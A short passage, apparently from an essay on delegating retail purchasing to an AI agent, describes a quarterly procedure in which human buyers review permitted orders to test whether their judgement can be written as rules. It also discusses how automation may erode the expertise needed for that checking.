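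1. Each quarter, two experienced buyers separately review 200 permitted orders and mark any they would have refused.
2. They write down their reasons, and the retailer turns as many as it can into rules.
3. In the next quarter, the buyers review new orders without seeing what those rules would have flagged.
4. The retailer counts how many of the buyers' new objections the rules would have caught, and how many good orders they would have stopped.

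If the rules catch, say, 80% of the new objections and stop few good orders, most of the buyers' judgement about these products can be written down as rules. If they catch, say, 20%, the retailer should leave more decisions to people. The buyers may also disagree, and where they do, neither one's judgement is a reliable standard for the rules.

The test depends on experienced buyers, and delegation may reduce their number. Catalini and colleagues point out that people gain expertise by doing routine work, so automating entry-level tasks removes the training for people who would later do the checking. The retailer could reserve some ordinary orders for junior buyers, even when the agent would place them faster. This would cost a little each month, and the benefit might not appear for years.
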